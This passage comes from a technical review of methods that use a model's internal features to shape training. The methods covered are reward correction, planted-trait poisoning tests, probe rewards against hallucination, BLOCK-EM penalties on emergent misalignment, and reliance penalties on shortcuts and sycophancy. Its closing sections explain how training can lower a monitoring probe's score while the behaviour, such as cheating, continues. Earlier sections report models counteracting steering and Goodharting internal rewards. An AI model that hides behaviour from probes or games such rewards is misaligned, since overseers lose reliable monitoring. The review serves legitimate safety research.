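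The final value of βΔ_θ depends on how consistent the labels are. Suppose annotators see many such pairs and prefer the accurate, bold answer 95% of the time. Ordinary DPO settles where σ(βΔ_θ) is 0.95, so βΔ_θ is about 3. With the correction, βΔ_θ + 2 settles at about 3, so βΔ_θ is about 1, which is the preference due to accuracy. With a correction of 4, βΔ_θ would be about −1, and the model would learn to avoid the more accurate answer.

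If annotators prefer the bold answer every time, the loss keeps falling as Δ_θ grows, with or without the correction. The correction reduces the incentive from 0.69 to 0.13 but does not remove it, so protection also depends on stopping training in time.

The framework also assumes that the concepts are statistically independent, so that a developer can change one term without affecting the others. Suppose the reward gives one point for bold text and one for tables, and a probe for bold text also responds to tables at 80% strength. Subtracting the probe's score removes the whole point for bold text, but also 0.8 of the point for tables. The correction would reduce the second concept's reward in the same way even if the developer wanted to keep that concept.

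### Finding what a dataset rewards

A developer also has to know which concepts to correct. Bhalla and colleagues looked for them in Dolci, an open dataset from the Allen Institute for AI whose preference data contains 259,922 pairs. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's supervised examples and used an SAE to find the features active in each response. They grouped features that tend to occur together, then compared preferred and rejected responses.

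If six of a group's ten features are active only in the preferred response and one is active only in the rejected response, the pair's score for that group is (6 − 1)/10, or 0.5. The researchers sorted the pairs by topic, ignoring which response the annotators preferred, and looked for topics where the average score differed from that in the rest of the data. They kept only differences that had the same sign in both halves of the dataset.

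These scores were good predictors of how the model's features would change during DPO, with an R² of 0.9 (1 is a perfect fit). The researchers measured the changes on prompts from Dolci itself, so this result does not establish how well the method predicts behaviour on other prompts. A second analysis, which started from particular kinds of prompt, predicted less well, with an R² of 0.58. Many of its clusters covered only about 0.1% of the data.

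The audit found that some preferred responses complied with unsafe requests. Others flattered users who proposed speculative physics, included links when answering questions on sensitive subjects, contained questionable fan fiction, or taught the model details of benchmarks.

### Planted traits and formatting habits

To test the corrections on a known target, the researchers planted traits in the data, including formality, overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins. They rewrote about 5% of the supervised responses to show the trait and replaced about 5% of the preference pairs with pairs whose preferred response showed it. They needed the supervised step because a tilt only multiplies existing probabilities, so a response with a probability of one in a million is still very rare after a twentyfold increase.

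In the goblin experiment, the poisoned model mentioned goblins in half of its responses to OLMES, a set of tests that emphasises reasoning and mathematics. Reward shaping, steering, inoculation prompting and token filtering all reduced the planted traits substantially, though by different amounts. Token filtering worked less well on diffuse traits like formality, which aren't tied to particular words.

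This test was favourable because GPT-4.1-mini wrote both the planted responses and the examples from which the researchers built their trait vectors. The vectors identified the traits with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of at least 0.96 out of 1.

Token filtering also shows how closely blocking and reshaping can resemble each other. In ordinary next-token training, leaving a token out of the loss has the same effect as setting its gradient to zero for every parameter. Either way, the update is the gradient of a loss that excludes the token, so the incentive to predict that token is gone, whereas blocking a feature direction leaves the incentive in place.

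The next experiment targeted five habits that models learn from Dolci itself: bold text, em dashes, emoji, horizontal rules and tables. A program could count these exactly, so the results did not depend on a judge model. Bhalla and colleagues corrected for one habit at a time and measured all five each time. The score for each habit was the percentage of DPO's change in its rate that the correction reversed. For example, if DPO had raised the use of bold from 20% of responses to 60%, a corrected model that used it in 30% would score 75%.

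Token filtering and reward shaping did best overall and mostly preserved performance on OLMES. But the overall score averaged each habit's recovery across runs that targeted different habits, so methods also scored higher for changing habits they were not supposed to change. Every method had strong side effects on these other habits. A linear probe trained to detect one habit often detected elaborate formatting in general, so filtering or shaping with it reduced the other habits too.

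SAE features were more selective but weaker. An SAE may split bold text into several features, such as bold in Markdown and bold in LaTeX, and correcting only one leaves the others in place. A developer must therefore choose between a broad detector that removes too much and a narrow one that misses some of the unwanted behavior.

A different side effect, described in the subtitle of *Reward Bias Substitution*, is that correcting a reward along a single axis can redirect the optimisation pressure elsewhere. For example, tables might become more common after a developer penalises bold text. In the Dolci experiment, the habits generally became less common together, as expected when a detector responds to all of them.

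### Refusing harmful requests

DPO on Dolci made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. It also made them less likely to refuse harmless ones, so fully undoing its effects would bring back some unnecessary refusals. The aim was to restore or strengthen refusal of harmful requests without adding refusals of harmless ones.

Bhalla and colleagues tested this on Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3.1-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. They trained the largest model on a different preference dataset, Tulu 3, and DPO weakened that model's safeguards too, so the problem is not limited to Dolci. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently produced the desired combination across the four models, and it kept much of DPO's improvement on OLMES. The researchers left inoculation prompting out of the reported comparison because its benefits were inconsistent or absent.

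Reward shaping has an advantage over filtering here because it can reverse the effect of examples that teach compliance, while filtering can only remove them. In the earlier calculation, a correction larger than the concept's share of the reward pushed the model in the opposite direction. Increasing the shaping strength made the models refuse more harmful requests but generally lowered their OLMES performance.

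Steering was less successful. The first version steered on the preferred responses to amplify refusal. To see what training had done, the researchers added a refusal vector to the finished models at increasing strengths and measured how often the models refused. The vector had less effect on the model trained with steering, and recomputing it from that model's activations only partly restored its effect.

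They suggest that the model learned to counteract the steering at the chosen layer. The steering was meant to amplify refusal, but the preference data favoured compliance, which gave the model an incentive to counteract it. This is a conjecture, because the weaker response to the vector shows that training changed how the model represents or uses refusal, but not why.

The second version added the refusal vector on the rejected responses, which sometimes contain refusals that a developer wants to keep. If the vector accounts for a refusal, there is less training pressure to weaken the model's own tendency to refuse. Under the DPO loss, whether this can work depends on which copy of the model receives the vector. Suppose the vector raises the log-probability of a rejected refusal by 2 in the reference model π₀. Then Δ_θ rises by 2, and the loss falls before training has changed anything. If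 the vector instead raised that log-probability by 2 only in the trained model, Δ_θ would fall by 2 and training would push harder against refusal.

Steering on rejected responses worked better and preserved more of the refusal vector's effect. This contrast complicates Goodfire's distinction, because steering is one of its main examples of reshaping the landscape. If the researchers' explanation is right, reshaping the landscape can also lead the model to circumvent the intervention when it opposes what the training data reinforces. They think reward shaping avoids this because it changes the loss without fixing which layer must account for the change.

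### Concepts that cannot be separated

The corrections worked less well on behaviours that appear only in certain contexts. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent four such behaviours that the audit had found in Dolci: flattery about physics, questionable fan fiction, knowledge of benchmarks, and links, almost always invented, in answers about sensitive subjects. On average, the corrections reduced the behaviours, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. The researchers reported the best of several methods for each behaviour, which tends to make corrections look more effective than they are, so the three weak results are stronger evidence that such behaviours are hard to correct.

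Removing examples from the preference data may not be enough to stop DPO from amplifying a behaviour. The researchers searched for telltale patterns of fan fiction and filtered out the matching preference pairs, but DPO still somewhat increased the model's tendency to write it. They found a much larger cluster of similar stories in the supervised data, so the model had probably learned to write them before DPO began. Other preference pairs that reward fiction in general could then strengthen that tendency.

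General sycophancy was also hard to reduce. The model already scored high on sycophancy tests before DPO, and DPO raised the score only slightly. Reward shaping brought the score back to about its earlier level, but stronger shaping did not reduce it further and made the model worse on OLMES. By contrast, the model became steadily more playful as shaping strength increased, and its performance fell roughly in proportion. The researchers attribute the difference to the data, which contained few clear examples of sycophancy outside the physics cluster.

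A deeper difficulty is that sycophancy relies on abilities a useful assistant needs. To flatter someone, a model has to work out what the person believes and wants to hear, which is part of what psychologists call theory of mind. Explaining a subject at the right level or noticing a misunderstanding requires the same ability.

Suppose a user states a false belief and the model can give one of three answers. The reward slightly favours the flattering one. A developer could change the reward to penalise paying attention to the user's beliefs or, more narrowly, endorsing a false one.

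| Answer | Original reward | After subtracting attention to the user's beliefs | After subtracting endorsement of a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the false belief | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Explains why the belief is false | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Ignores the belief | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The broad correction ranks the best answer last, because explaining the mistake requires as much attention to the user's beliefs as flattery does. The narrow correction ranks it first, but still needs training data that contain such explanations.

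Bhalla and colleagues propose that future methods account for how concepts are related. They suggest, for example, subtracting from a narrow concept's score the part that a broader concept predicts. A sycophancy detector would then stop responding to politeness or legitimate agreement. They have not yet tested this.

### Features as rewards

A developer can build a new reward from a model's internal features instead of correcting an existing one. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this approach at Goodfire to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google language model. In its announcement, also titled *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire presents the work as the first concrete demonstration of the programme in McGrath's essay on intentional design.

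Checking facts is expensive, but a model's activations often contain information about whether its claims are true. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model with web search, check about 5 million claims from Gemma's answers to questions in subjects such as medicine, law and history. It found 23% of them unsupported. Using its labels, they trained four small probes on Gemma's activations. Reinforcement learning then worked as follows:

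1. The model being trained answers a question that calls for many facts.
2. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the answer. One probe on its activations locates the factual claims, and another flags those with an estimated probability of at least 0.7 of being false.
3. The model being trained sees each flagged claim again in a separate context. It chooses whether to maintain, correct or retract the claim and writes a short continuation. It makes 32 attempts per claim.
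4. The frozen copy reads each attempt. One of two reward probes, for corrections or for retractions, estimates the probability that the attempt dealt properly with a false claim. The frozen copy also serves as a judge that gives little or no reward to illegible or vague attempts.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

Retractions are easier to learn than corrections, so the researchers capped the reward for retractions at 0.65, compared with 0.95 for corrections. They also adjusted the reward during training to keep corrections at about 60% of the attempts.

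No gradient passes through the probes. In its basic form, reinforcement learning estimates the gradient of the average reward as

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big],$$

where R(y) is just a number that multiplies the gradient of the response's log-probability. The update therefore carries no information about how the activations would have to change to raise the probe's score. Because the probe reads a frozen copy, the trained model also cannot raise the score by representing the same text differently. It has to write different text. It could still find text that misleads the frozen copy, which the judge and a penalty on drifting from the original model are meant to discourage.

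#### Where the 58% came from

Prasad and colleagues report that the full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Most of that reduction required probes and interventions while the model was answering. Without them, the trained model made about 15.8 unsupported claims per answer, compared with about 17.5 for the original model, a reduction of 10%.

When the system inserted corrections and retractions into the answer as the model wrote it, the model became more careful in the text that followed, which lowered the number to about 9.6 and accounts for another 35 points of the reduction. The remaining 13 points come from the false claims that the interventions corrected or withdrew, minus the harm from challenging true claims. The system generated 32 candidate interventions for each flagged claim and used the reward probes to help choose one. With a single candidate, the total reduction was about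 57%.

Monitoring and inserted interventions also reduced the original model's hallucinations by about 31% without any training, so training added roughly 26 points to the single-candidate result. Much of the gain came from better interventions. When the model made a single attempt to deal with a false claim, the share it properly corrected rose from 4% to 17%, and the share it properly retracted rose from 13% to 36%. Gemini judged these outcomes, so the improvement was more than a higher score from the probes.

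But Gemini had also supplied the training labels, using much the same prompts and tools. If it consistently labeled some kind of false claim as true, the error would affect both the probes and the evaluation. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

Training also made the model less likely to stand by true claims. The monitor wrongly flagged about one true claim per answer. The original model stood by 29% to 44% of these claims, depending on the run, while the trained model stood by almost none. This is unsurprising, because the reward probes learned only from attempts to correct or retract false claims, and an attempt received no reward if the judge read it as standing by the original claim. The 58% figure already accounts for the resulting damage, but the model still learned to accept the monitor's flags where its designers would have wanted it to defend a true statement.

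#### Side effects and the condition of the probe

The trained model performed about as well as the original on ten standard tests. The largest drop was from 69.2% to 67.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it had not simply become less informative. Gemini rated its answers better in 50.9% of blind comparisons.

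In about 3% of answers, the inserted interventions led to a mistaken retraction near the start, which derailed the rest. In one, the model said it had never heard of the court case the user asked about, then repeatedly retracted its own statements about it.

The reward probes also worked as well on the trained model as on the frozen original. When Prasad and colleagues used them to help choose the best of 32 interventions, the chosen intervention properly corrected or retracted the false claim about 55% of the time, whichever model's activations the probes read. A developer can therefore run the probes on the trained model without keeping the original in memory. The test covered 360 training steps, and the researchers acknowledge that further optimisation might teach a model to evade the probe.

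Scoring the first 300 steps with the probe reward cost about $3,800, whereas using Gemini with web search would have cost an estimated $344,000. A cheaper alternative is to have Gemma grade its own interventions in words, but in an earlier version of the project, training on those grades made the model hallucinate more.

Results from outside Goodfire are less encouraging. In a Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles. A linear probe could identify correct solutions almost perfectly, but when they added its score to the reward, performance collapsed. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* tested SAE features as a reward for a robot-control model. Candidate actions selected by this reward scored far higher on it than random choices, but the robot did not succeed more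 often. A feature can therefore predict success well and still be a poor reward, because optimisation favours outputs that raise the score for reasons other than success.

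## Adding a penalty on internal features to the loss

Prasad and colleagues kept the gradient from passing through their probes, so the model could raise its score only by writing different text. A penalty on internal features drops that precaution by adding a measurement of the network's activations to the loss, so backpropagation changes the weights to lower that measurement directly. The penalty can measure a feature's presence in the activations or how much the output depends on that feature.

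### Penalising a feature's presence

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) penalised features that cause emergent misalignment. They work at Carnegie Mellon University, so their results are independent of Goodfire, although their main experiments use an SAE that Goodfire released.

To find the features, they first let a model go wrong. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one epoch on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice and compared the result with the original model on 44 general prompts. The SAE has about 131,000 features and reads the 20th of the model's 32 layers. The search had three stages:

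1. Measure how much each feature's average activation differs between the two models. Keep the 250 features that rose most and the 250 that fell most.
2. Steer the original model along each feature's vector, in the direction of the change, and check whether misaligned answers become more common. Steer the misaligned model the opposite way and check whether they become rarer. Keep the 40 features with the largest combined effect from each group.
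3. Vary the steering strength for each remaining feature to find the strongest setting that leaves at most 10% of answers incoherent. Rank the features by their effect at that strength and keep the best 20.

The steering tests matter because many features change during fine-tuning without causing any misbehaviour. Penalising 20 random features did not reduce misalignment, and penalising the 20 that had changed most reduced it only partly.

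The protected fine-tune then starts again from the original model, with a frozen copy of it reading the same text. Let z be a feature's activation in the model being trained and z⁰ its activation in the frozen copy. K⁺ is the set of chosen features that misalignment strengthens, and K⁻ the set that it weakens. The penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}}=\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\sum_{k\in K^{+}}\max\big(0,\,z_{t,k}-z^{0}_{t,k}\big)^2+\sum_{k\in K^{-}}\max\big(0,\,z^{0}_{t,k}-z_{t,k}\big)^2\Big],$$

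averaged over the tokens t of the training responses, and training minimises the ordinary loss plus λ times this penalty. Suppose a feature in K⁺ has an activation of 2 in the frozen copy. An activation of 3.5 in the trained model adds 2.25 to the penalty, while an activation of 1 adds nothing. The model may therefore keep using these features as much as it did before, and may weaken those in K⁺ freely.

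#### Results after one epoch

Ordinary fine-tuning on financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers to 29 new prompts from 0% to 40%. With a penalty weight of λ = 1,000, the rate was 21%. With λ = 100,000, it was 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent. Penalizing the same 20 features, which were found with financial data, at λ = 13,000 reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six domains of harmful data. Incoherent answers increased by 2.72 percentage points, and performance in the trained domain fell by 4.14%.

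Performance here means giving the bad advice the model was trained to give, so the method had to keep that harmful behaviour while stopping it from spreading. Deleting persona directions from the forward pass had removed both the bad advice and its spread. The results may differ because BLOCK-EM leaves each feature at its original level, whereas deletion also removes whatever the model was already using.

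Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the whole search for Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B and got similar results. In the 8B model, a larger set of 42 features worked even better. They report several figures for this set, with reductions of 95% to 98% and in-domain performance 25% to 40% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning.

They also found that, at similar levels of in-domain performance, BLOCK-EM prevented more misalignment than inoculation prompting, preventative steering, steering after training, or KL regularisation, which penalises divergence between the outputs of the trained and original models. KL regularisation tended to hold back the intended learning too, because it penalises every change to the output, including the bad advice the model was supposed to learn.

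A stronger KL baseline may have been possible. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) studied traits that pass between models through seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. It found that a KL penalty that was strong early in training and then faded worked better than a constant one. Ustaomeroglu and Qu varied the weight of their KL penalty between runs but do not report trying such a schedule.

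The 93% reduction is also in a single rate, the share of answers that judge models scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that such rates depend on the judge, the threshold and the prompts, and that a low overall rate can hide large changes in individual behaviours. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation and later fine-tuning on harmless data can both leave misalignment that only a suitable context triggers. BLOCK-EM was evaluated on general prompts and has not yet been tested for this.

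### The return of misalignment

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs with the penalty, misalignment gradually came back, even at high penalty strengths. With λ = 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two epochs. The penalty stayed close to zero throughout, so the model had not simply strengthened the 20 penalized features despite the higher loss.

The two-weight model gives one way this could happen. Suppose an engineer adds a penalty of λ·max(0, b − 0.2)², with λ = 10, on b, the weight that writes the trait, and leaves u, the weight that reads it, free to change. The trait's strength then takes about 10 units of time to get halfway to its target, compared with 0.54 without the penalty. It still reaches the target eventually, because u can grow to 5 while b returns to 0.2, where the penalty is zero. If the engineer freezes u at 1, the trait's strength settles at 0.24,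 unless another path in the network can supply the rest.

The penalty's gradient doesn't reach the layers after the 20th, just as it doesn't reach u. Freezing those layers cut misalignment on the financial data from 38% to 3% over one epoch, with almost no extra incoherence and no loss of in-domain performance. With longer training, however, misalignment returned even with the layers frozen.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations:

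- **Drift:** the SAE's features may have changed their meaning as the model changed, so the penalty no longer measured the right thing.
- **Incomplete coverage:** other directions at layer 20 may be able to carry the misalignment.
- **Downstream bypass:** the later layers may have learned to recover the misalignment from what remained at layer 20.

The freezing experiment shows that the model doesn't need a downstream bypass. In a second experiment, the researchers used activation patching on the model in which misalignment had returned, replacing its layer-20 activation with the original model's for every token it generated. Misalignment fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. The trained later layers were still in place, so they could not produce the misalignment without a signal from layer 20. They may still have helped by learning to respond to that signal more strongly.

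The evidence against drift is weaker. The SAE still reconstructed the activations well after extended training, but it could do so even if some features had changed meaning. The penalty was near zero, but it was computed only on the tokens of the training responses, so it doesn't rule out that the 20 features became active again on the general prompts where the misalignment appeared.

One explanation for the return of misalignment, that the penalty misses some relevant features, has direct support. A new search of the model in which misalignment had returned found 20 features at layer 20 that could still steer it. Their effect was, on average, about 60% as large as that of the original 20. Expanding the penalty to 100 features by adding newly found ones kept misalignment lower at every epoch and penalty strength tested, but did not eliminate it. Larger sets also tend to reduce in-domain performance,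 and combining a large set with a strong penalty can destabilise training. The penalty worked much less well at the last layer than at layer 20.

Stopping early may be the simplest precaution. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that emergent misalignment appears late in ordinary fine-tuning, after the model has learned the task, and that stopping in time avoids it. In the financial experiment, one epoch without a penalty produced 40% misalignment, so the safe period can be short, though BLOCK-EM seems to extend it.

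### Expression and reliance

A company that uses a model to screen résumés may want it to ignore applicants' gender. The model could still represent gender, perhaps because it needs to follow pronouns in a reference letter. The company cares about whether the score would change if the applicant's gender did. Fel and colleagues call a concept's presence in outputs or activations its expression, and the output's dependence on the concept its reliance. By these definitions, BLOCK-EM limits expression in the activations.

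A model can rely on a feature without expressing it in its output. For example, it has to rely on recognising harm to refuse a harmful request, but its answer should express nothing harmful. The résumé model, on the other hand, may express gender internally without relying on it. A person who reads the résumé can see that it mentions gender, but finding out whether the score depends on gender requires examining the model's computation.

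Fine-tuning data can tie a task to an unrelated factor, such as a political slant in financial advice. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper from Spotify, argues that training should remove this correlation and leave the factor itself alone, because the pretrained model may need it for legitimate parts of the task.

### Penalising dependence

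With R(θ) for the task loss and ω(θ) for the violation, the constrained problem that Fel and colleagues start from, for either kind of rule, is

$$\min_\theta R(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \omega(\theta)\le\varepsilon,$$

where ε is the tolerance. In practice they minimise R + λω. For reliance, they split the network at one layer into an encoder, which produces the activation z, and a readout s(z), such as the score for one class. Let v be the concept's direction, with length one. The penalty is

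$$\omega=\mathbb{E}\big[\nu(z,v)^2\big],$$

where ν is an attribution, a number for how much the readout depends on the concept. The simplest choice, called Gradient, is ⟨∇s(z), v⟩, the rate at which the output changes as the activation moves along v. Gradient × Input multiplies this rate by ⟨z, v⟩, the amount of the concept present. Shuffle swaps in the amount from another example and records how much the output changes.

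Suppose the readout is s(z) = w·z with w = (1, 0.5), the activation is (3, 2), and the concept lies along the second axis. The concept's Gradient attribution is 0.5, and its Gradient × Input attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1. If training changes w to (1, 0), both become zero. The activation is still (3, 2), so a probe can read the concept as well as before, but the output no longer depends on it.

The idea has a precedent in image classification. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) added a term to the loss that penalised the output's gradient with respect to parts of the input that a person had marked as irrelevant. Fel and colleagues apply the same kind of penalty to a direction inside the network, so nobody has to mark each image. Penalising a gradient requires differentiating a derivative, which usually takes a second backward pass.

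#### When the penalty costs nothing

A reliance penalty is most useful when the network could do the task equally well without the penalized concept. Suppose a wanted feature c and a shortcut q always have the same value in the training data, either 1 or −1, and the prediction is w_c·c + w_q·q. If the target equals c, the squared-error loss is ½(w_c + w_q − 1)². Starting from zero, ordinary gradient descent gives each feature a weight of 0.5. Adding the penalty ½λw_q² makes w_c = 1 and w_q = 0 the only minimum, for any positive λ. The prediction error there is zero, so the task loss has no gradient toward using the shortcut.

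Fel and colleagues prove a general version for linear readouts on fixed activations. If at least one of the best solutions to the task ignores the concept, adding the penalty selects exactly the best solutions that ignore it. The choice of attribution does not affect which solutions the penalty selects.

But if the shortcut carries information that nothing else supplies, the penalty suppresses the shortcut and leaves most of the incentive to use it. The earlier penalty on the trait in the output had the same effect.

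The argument so far also assumes that v is the right direction throughout training. If the encoder is also learning, it can stop representing the concept or move it to a direction that the penalty doesn't cover.

### Birds, dogs and chest X-rays

Fel and colleagues built a version of Waterbirds, a standard test of whether a classifier relies on shortcuts when telling landbirds from waterbirds. In their 2,066 training images, every landbird appears against land and every waterbird against water, so it's impossible to tell from the labels whether the bird or the background matters. The test images show each type of bird on both backgrounds. The main measure is worst-group accuracy, the classifier's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background.

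They estimated the background direction by pasting 64 birds onto both backgrounds and averaging the difference in activations. This requires some images in which bird and background vary separately, but no labels for the birds.

When every layer of DINOv2 was trainable, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. Penalties at the last layer raised it to between 93% and 97.7%, and penalties at an intermediate layer raised it to between 85.9% and 93.8%. When DINOv2 was frozen and only the readout was trained, all seven penalties gave more than 94%.

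The choice of direction mattered more than the choice of penalty. In one comparison with a frozen encoder, the difference of means gave about 90%, while a trained probe's direction gave about 80%. A probe's direction can differ from the one along which the concept changes the activation.

#### Conditional rules

A penalty can also apply only in some contexts. Using features from an SAE, Fel and colleagues switched penalties on or off depending on which features were active in an image. They trained a readout to recognize English springers, a dog breed, by the tongue when it is visible and by the ears otherwise. Maps of the readout's sensitivity matched this rule.

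In a similar experiment, the readout was supposed to recognise golf balls by the tee if there was one, and by the ball if not. Covering the tee in the image lowered the golf-ball score by about 27%, while covering the ball lowered it by about 7%. These experiments on ImageNet classes show how precisely a penalty can control what a readout uses. They are less informative about unwanted features because the encoder was frozen and could not adapt to the penalty.

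#### Chest drains

The test on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, is closer to a real problem. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to look for the drain. Fel and colleagues selected 1,152 training images in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did. A linear readout trained on these images, using a frozen medical image model, had a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, compared with 56.0% when trained on data balanced between the groups.

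Penalising reliance on the drain closed most of this gap when the direction came from drain annotations. The researchers then used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to find the shortcut. For each of 120 SAE features, it was shown the images that activated the feature most and scored how likely the feature was to be spurious. One version of the prompt mentioned drains, and another mentioned only cues that were not evidence of the disease. Penalties based on the features found with either prompt matched or slightly exceeded balanced training in several cases.

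The search was not fully autonomous, because it relied on drain labels. The language model never saw them, but the researchers used them to assemble the 600 images from which they computed the directions, with equal numbers for each combination of disease and drain. The test set has only 25 patients per combination, so a single patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 points. An accuracy of 56% is still poor for a medical classifier, so the penalty removed the shortcut without making the disease easy for the classifier to detect.

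### Sycophancy with no sycophantic examples

The hardest test concerned sycophancy, a trait that nobody could find in the data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reported that the language model OLMo 3 becomes much more sycophantic during DPO. The sycophancy rate is the share of multiple-choice answers that the model changes after a user tells it they are wrong.

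Most of the preferred responses in the data come from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from the smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model is more than ten times as sycophantic, and OLMo may be learning the overall difference between the two. When Fel and colleagues had a language model judge the responses, it marked fewer than 1% as sycophantic, and more of those were rejected responses than preferred ones. Removing the 30,000 pairs that most activated a sycophancy direction reduced sycophancy only slightly.

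The researchers penalised how much the preference margin depended on sycophancy. The margin is how much more strongly the model favours the preferred response than the rejected one. To find a direction for sycophancy in the model's activations, they took the model before DPO and compared its activations on replies that gave in to the user with those on replies that held firm. Steering the model along this direction could move its sycophancy rate from 0% to 90%, so the direction affects the behaviour.

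With a Gradient × Input penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model kept roughly the sycophancy rate it had before DPO, while its DPO loss and its average score on six benchmarks came close to those of ordinary DPO. Preventative steering with the same direction did moderately well. Data filtering, reward shaping and inoculation prompting did no better than lowering the learning rate, which loses the benefits of DPO along with the sycophancy. Fel and colleagues suspect that these three methods need recognisable examples of the trait, of which this dataset has hardly any.

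The same penalty worked at strengths between 0.1 and 1 in models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter result is the least certain, because DPO without the penalty increased that model's sycophancy less.

Other versions of the penalty, such as Shuffle, had worked well on birds but failed on sycophancy. An experiment with the finished 7-billion-parameter models may help explain this. Fel and colleagues copied blocks of weights from the penalised model into the ordinary DPO model. Copying five consecutive blocks that ended at or just after the penalised layer transferred up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy and changed the average benchmark score by at most 0.6 points. Copying single blocks from after the penalised layer transferred none of the reduction.

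If the penalty had mainly taught the readout to ignore sycophancy, the important changes should have been in the later layers. They were in the earlier layers, which suggests that those layers changed their outputs. Gradient × Input can encourage this because it also shrinks when less of the concept is present. So this penalty on reliance may have worked partly by changing how strongly the concept is expressed.

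### Opposing an incentive and removing it

Both penalties add a term to the loss but leave the loss on the training data unchanged. BLOCK-EM penalizes strengthening 20 features, but the model can still lower its loss on the training data by arriving at the same misaligned behaviour by other means. Misalignment returned, which suggests that it still lowered that loss. A model that has become malicious in general might predict bad financial advice slightly better, and over several epochs a small advantage can be enough to bring the misalignment back.

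A reliance penalty also opposes the incentive to use the background at first. But on Waterbirds, the shape of the bird predicts the label as well as the background does, so as the network learns to use the bird, its error shrinks and the incentive weakens. The same reasoning applies to the logarithmic loss that classifiers usually train with, even though it never quite reaches zero. In the example with c and q, this loss balances the penalty at w_q = σ(−m)/λ, where m is the total weight on both features and σ is the logistic function. With λ = 1, w_q is 0.12 when m is 2 and 0.007 when m is 5, so longer training should weaken the shortcut.

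That prediction holds only while the penalty matches how the model currently represents the concept. In DINOv2, the representation of the background shifts away from a fixed penalty direction. When Fel and colleagues recomputed the direction every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% and stayed there. When they recomputed it every 5,000 steps, dependence on the background grew back between updates. BLOCK-EM kept its features fixed throughout each run. The one attempt to update them, by adding new features and restarting the run, reduced the return of misalignment.

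If the concept lowers the loss more than anything else, a reliance penalty should do no better than BLOCK-EM over long training. The surgical ink on skin lesions is such a case, and the chest drain may be another, since a drain is easier to see than a collapsed lung. The sycophancy result looks more promising, because the penalised model fitted the preference data about as well as the ordinary one, which suggests that sycophancy would have lowered its loss only slightly. But that model trained for a single epoch of 975 updates, and BLOCK-EM also seemed to work after one epoch. Fel and colleagues leave longer training to future work.

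## Whether the unwanted feature can still be read after training

A model that no longer flatters its users after training may have stopped representing sycophancy, or it may represent it in a form that the original probe misses, and its behaviour alone does not show which. The difference matters because developers use probes to monitor finished models as well as to train them. If training has changed the activations a probe reads, the probe may give low scores even if the behaviour remains.

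### Two ways to lower a probe's score

Suppose training penalises a model whenever a probe detects an unwanted concept in its responses. Let π_θ(y) be the probability that the model writes response y, and let c_θ(y) be the cost that the probe assigns to y. The cost depends on the weights θ because the probe reads activations that those weights produce. The average cost ω is the sum of π_θ(y)c_θ(y) over all responses, and the product rule splits its gradient in two:

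$$\nabla_\theta\,\omega=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[c_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{changes which responses the model writes}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\,c_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{changes the score of a given response}}.$$

Fel and colleagues write out the same split token by token. To see why the split matters, suppose a model cheats in 30% of its responses, and the probe assigns a penalty of 2 to cheating and 0 to everything else. The average penalty is 0.6. Training can lower it to 0.2 by reducing cheating to 10% of responses. It can also reach 0.2 by changing the activations so that the penalty for cheating falls to 0.67, while the model still cheats in 30% of responses.

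Which terms apply depends on the reader, the network whose activations the probe scores. With an attached reader, the model in training reads its own responses and the gradient passes through the score, so both terms apply. With a detached reader, the trainer treats the score as a constant during backpropagation, which removes the second term. The model still reads its own responses, so the score of a given response can drift as a side effect of other learning. A frozen reader is a copy of the starting model or another model that stays fixed, so the score of a given response doesn't depend on θ and never changes. Prasad and colleagues used a frozen reader to reduce hallucinations.

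These options don't fit neatly into either blocking or reshaping. An attached penalty reshapes the loss, and training follows its full gradient. Detaching the score blocks part of that gradient, and the remaining updates may not be the gradient of any function. Freezing the reader gives training a proper objective again. Blocking usually fails because the task still rewards the unwanted feature, but detaching removes a gradient term that comes from the added penalty. The main way left to reduce the penalty is then to write different responses, which is what the designer wanted. Neither detaching nor freezing prevents the model from learning to write text that the probe misjudges.

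### Moved, erased or stored in a product

Fel and colleagues describe three outcomes for a concept that training acts against. They observed all three when they trained DINOv2 on the bird photographs.

The concept can move to another direction in the same layer, as the background did when the penalty's direction stayed fixed. The original probe then becomes less reliable, but a new linear probe can find the background again.

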